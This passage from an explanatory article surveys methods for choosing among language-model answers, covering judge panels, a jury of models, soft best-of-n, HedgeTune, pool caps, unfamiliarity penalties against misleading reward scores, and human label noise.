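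Panels of five beat single scorers by 2.8 points on average, but even the panels missed most of the roughly 37% of problems for which a correct answer was available. The test was hard because the small model that wrote the answers was right only 3% of the time.

### Why agreement can't reveal a shared error

If every judge on a panel gives answer A an 8 and answer B a 7, the scores fit two explanations equally well. Either A deserves an 8 and B a 7, or A deserves a 6 and every judge overrates it by 2. The scores are the same in both cases, so no analysis of them, including of how closely the judges agree, can show which explanation is right. Afrin and Shihab prove that, in general, an error shared by all the judges can always be relabelled as true quality without changing any score.

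Agreement can even increase as the panel becomes less reliable. If each judge's error variance stays at *v*, the expected disagreement within the panel and the variance of its average error add up to *v*. With nine judges and ρ = 0.4, disagreement is 0.53*v* and the variance of the average error is 0.47*v*. Raising ρ to 0.8 lowers disagreement to 0.18*v* and raises the variance of the average error to 0.82*v*.

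A small set of trusted labels can show which items the judges get wrong together. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* tested using 100 trusted labels to choose among voting rules, some of which gave less weight to judges with correlated errors. On all eight new factuality datasets, the procedure chose an ordinary majority vote.

### A jury that solves the problem itself

A panel of models can also help select among candidates without judging any of them. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had several models solve each problem once, then selected the candidate that matched their most common answer. The models never saw the candidates, so a persuasive wrong solution couldn't mislead them.

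Qwen3-235B wrote 12 candidates for each problem. The jury consisted of Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5.

| Test | Majority of the 12 | Generator scores its own answers | Jury | Best possible choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (30 problems) | 36.7% | 30.0% | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| MATH-500 | 95.2% | 93.2% | 96.6% | 98.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 65.4% | 62.2% | 72.6% | 79.1% |
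| GPQA | 33.3% | 26.3% | 35.9% | 53.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 43.8% | 43.9% | 46.2% | 48.9% |

The jury did better than the other two methods on every test, although its lead over the majority on GPQA could be due to chance. Liu attributes the advantage to wrong answers agreeing with each other less often than correct ones do. That is probably part of the explanation, since four different models also beat 32 samples from one model.

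However, the jurors may have been better at the problems than the generator. On AIME 2024, a mixed panel's most common answer was correct 70.0% of the time, more often than even a perfect choice among the 12 candidates would have been. Someone with access to these models would have done better to use the panel's answer directly. The GPQA and MMLU-Pro scores are also surprisingly low for such large models, so output limits or grading problems may have affected them.

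A jury still fails when its members share a misconception. Liu found that all members gave the same wrong answer 0.4% of the time on MATH-500, 3.0% on GPQA, 4.0% on OlympiadBench and 14.3% on MMLU-Pro, but never on AIME 2024. Like majority voting, the method needs answers that a program can match.

### Softer selection

When scores are useful in general but misleading at the very top, a program can use soft best-of-n, which doesn't always take the highest-scoring answer. It picks an answer at random, with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). For three answers with scores of 2, 1 and 0 and λ = 1, the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. Setting λ to 0 makes all answers equally likely, and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-n.

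The right λ depends on how the score fails. HedgeTune, which Khalaf and colleagues introduced, finds it from a sample of answers with both a score and a true quality. It converts the scores to percentiles, calculates the expected true quality for each setting, and looks for the point where it stops rising. For ordinary best-of-n, where *r*(*u*) is the true quality at percentile *u*, expected quality is the integral of *r*(*u*) × *n* × *u*^(*n*−1). HedgeTune sets the derivative with respect to *n* to zero:

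∫ *r*(*u*)(1 + *n* log *u*)*u*^(*n*−1) d*u* = 0

Khalaf and colleagues compared soft selection with ordinary best-of-n on 60,000 answers to one prompt, using a score they had made misleading only for the top 5%. With more than about 50 candidates, soft selection with a tuned λ gave about 10% higher true quality. In a second test with trained reward models, tuning either λ or *n* avoided the decline in true quality. Where a reward model was misleading throughout, the best λ was 0, which means ignoring the reward model.

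HedgeTune assumes that quality has at most one turning point. This does not always hold, so checking several settings is safer than trusting the first solution. Khalaf and colleagues suggest that a prompted judge could supply the true quality, but HedgeTune would then tune the selection to that judge's errors.

Softening also has a drawback, because it sometimes picks answers with low scores. In the earlier example where extreme length reduces quality, soft selection from an unlimited pool reaches a true quality of 0.00 at best. That is better than ordinary selection from 1,024 candidates (−0.24) but worse than ordinary selection from 18 (about 0.12). In this case, a developer would do better to generate fewer candidates than to soften selection.

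### Stopping early

Some stopping rules are designed only to save computation. The rules in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) weigh the computation needed for another sample against the chance of a better score, using an estimate of the 99th percentile as a benchmark. They are built to optimize the score itself, so if a bad answer gets an extreme score early, they stop and return it.

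Developers who have labelled answers can guard against misleading scores by capping the size of the pool. Gui and colleagues split the prompts for each task into two halves. If the four top-scoring answers out of 32 were less accurate than average in one half, they used that half to choose a cap and tested it on the other. The caps performed about as well as soft selection. Ordinary ranking accuracy was about as good as this check of the top answers at predicting where a cap would help, so the check may not be necessary.

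A cap that works for 32 candidates may not work for 1,000. If the score is misleading only for the top-scoring 0.1% of answers, the winner comes from that group 3% of the time with 32 candidates and 64% of the time with 1,024.

Yano and colleagues propose a rule that needs no labels. It fits two bell curves to the scores, treats the one with the higher average as the correct answers, and uses the crossover formula to decide when to stop. This is risky on hard problems. If the wrong answers have the higher average and the correct ones have the wider spread, accuracy eventually rises with more candidates, but the rule would mislabel the two groups, predict a decline, and stop too early.

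### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Pessimistic methods assume that scores are least reliable for unusual answers. InferenceTimePessimism, which Huang and colleagues introduced in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025), limits how far selection can move from the generator's usual output. It does this by accepting or rejecting samples at random, with rates that depend on the score. According to Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, it prevents decline but rarely beats best-of-n with a well-chosen pool size, because it penalises good and bad departures alike. (Block is an author of both papers, so this is not a rival's complaint.)

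Yu and colleagues instead lower each answer's score according to how unfamiliar it is, a method they call caution. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. The network predicts badly on answers unlike those it was trained on, so they use its error to measure unfamiliarity and subtract a multiple of that error from the reward model's score.

The generator was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and the network learned only from answers to GSM8K problems. Each cell gives the highest accuracy across pool sizes, then the accuracy with 512 candidates.

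| Test | Reward model | Reward model with caution | Unfamiliarity penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

Caution reduced the decline on all three tests but did not eliminate it. On the two harder tests, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical answer worked even better, so these results are stronger evidence that the reward model was poor there than evidence about how to use one. Some of the gain may also come from formatting. In an example from Yu and colleagues, the penalty ruled out an answer that was wrong but also ignored the required format.

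An excellent answer may be as unfamiliar as a bad one, in which case both receive the same penalty. The method also needs access to the scorer's internal features, which developers who use a judge through a company's interface don't have.

The methods differ in how much they depend on true labels:

| Method | Use of true labels |
|---|---|
| Soft best-of-n | To choose λ |
| HedgeTune | Required |
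| Cap on the pool (Gui and colleagues) | Required |
| Two-curve stopping rule (Yano and colleagues) | None, but it assumes that correct answers score higher on average |
| InferenceTimePessimism | To check how strong the limit should be |
| Caution | None to train the network, but some to choose the size of the penalty |

The results for caution depended on the size of the penalty. On GSM8K with 512 candidates, accuracy was 72.5% with a weak penalty and 81.0% with a strong one.

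### Exact checks and fresh human labels

Unlike more judging, an exact check gives information about true quality that doesn't depend on a judge. Even an incomplete check helps. Suppose 30% of a generator's programs are correct, and all of these pass a set of tests, as do 20% of the wrong ones. A program that passes the tests is correct 68% of the time. If a judge also accepts every correct program and half of the wrong ones, and its errors are independent of the tests, a program that passes both is correct 81% of the time. If the judge instead accepts every wrong program that the tests miss, as in Gozel's interval task, the figure stays at 68%.

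For essays, advice and most research ideas, no program can make such a check, and the alternative is to ask people to label answers. Their labels are most useful on the answers that selection returns, because a model judge can be accurate on ordinary answers but wrong about the winners. A developer needs about 1,500 labelled winners from each of two pool sizes to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 55% in the share of good winners. Using the same prompts for both pool sizes reduces the work, because a prompt that yields the same winner at both sizes needs no comparison.

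The chosen setting should also be tested on labels that were not used to choose it. If a developer tries 20 settings that are all truly 60% accurate, each on its own 400 labelled answers, the highest measured accuracy will be about 4.6 points too high on average. This is the same winner's curse that affects best-of-n. Testing the chosen setting on new labels removes this overestimate.

Firm guarantees require far more data. Afrin and Shihab used exact checks and a second reference score to derive a limit on how much a panel could overrate its selected answer. With 80 pairs of answers, the limit was too loose to be useful, and they estimate that a useful one would require about 100,000 pairs.

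Human labels contain errors. In six of the datasets that Rao and Callison-Burch used, a rater matched the rounded average of the other raters only 51–73% of the time. Random errors in the labels make a panel look worse than it is. If a panel of nine judges has a remaining error variance of 0.47 and the labels have an error variance of 0.30, comparing them gives an error variance of 0.77, and the extra 0.30 looks like an error that all nine judges share. A second, independent set of labels can correct for this, because its random errors are unrelated to those of the first.

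Correction is harder when the labels share the judges' biases. If raters and judges both reward confident prose, the judges' mistakes will look correct when checked against the labels. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation* (Sunkavalli, 2026) shows how to estimate the correlation between label errors and judge errors from at least two judges and two sets of labels, provided that a single common factor explains all the errors they share. Both real panels in the study, one of human raters and one of language models from six companies, failed a preliminary test of that assumption, so the method has yet to produce a valid estimate for a real panel.
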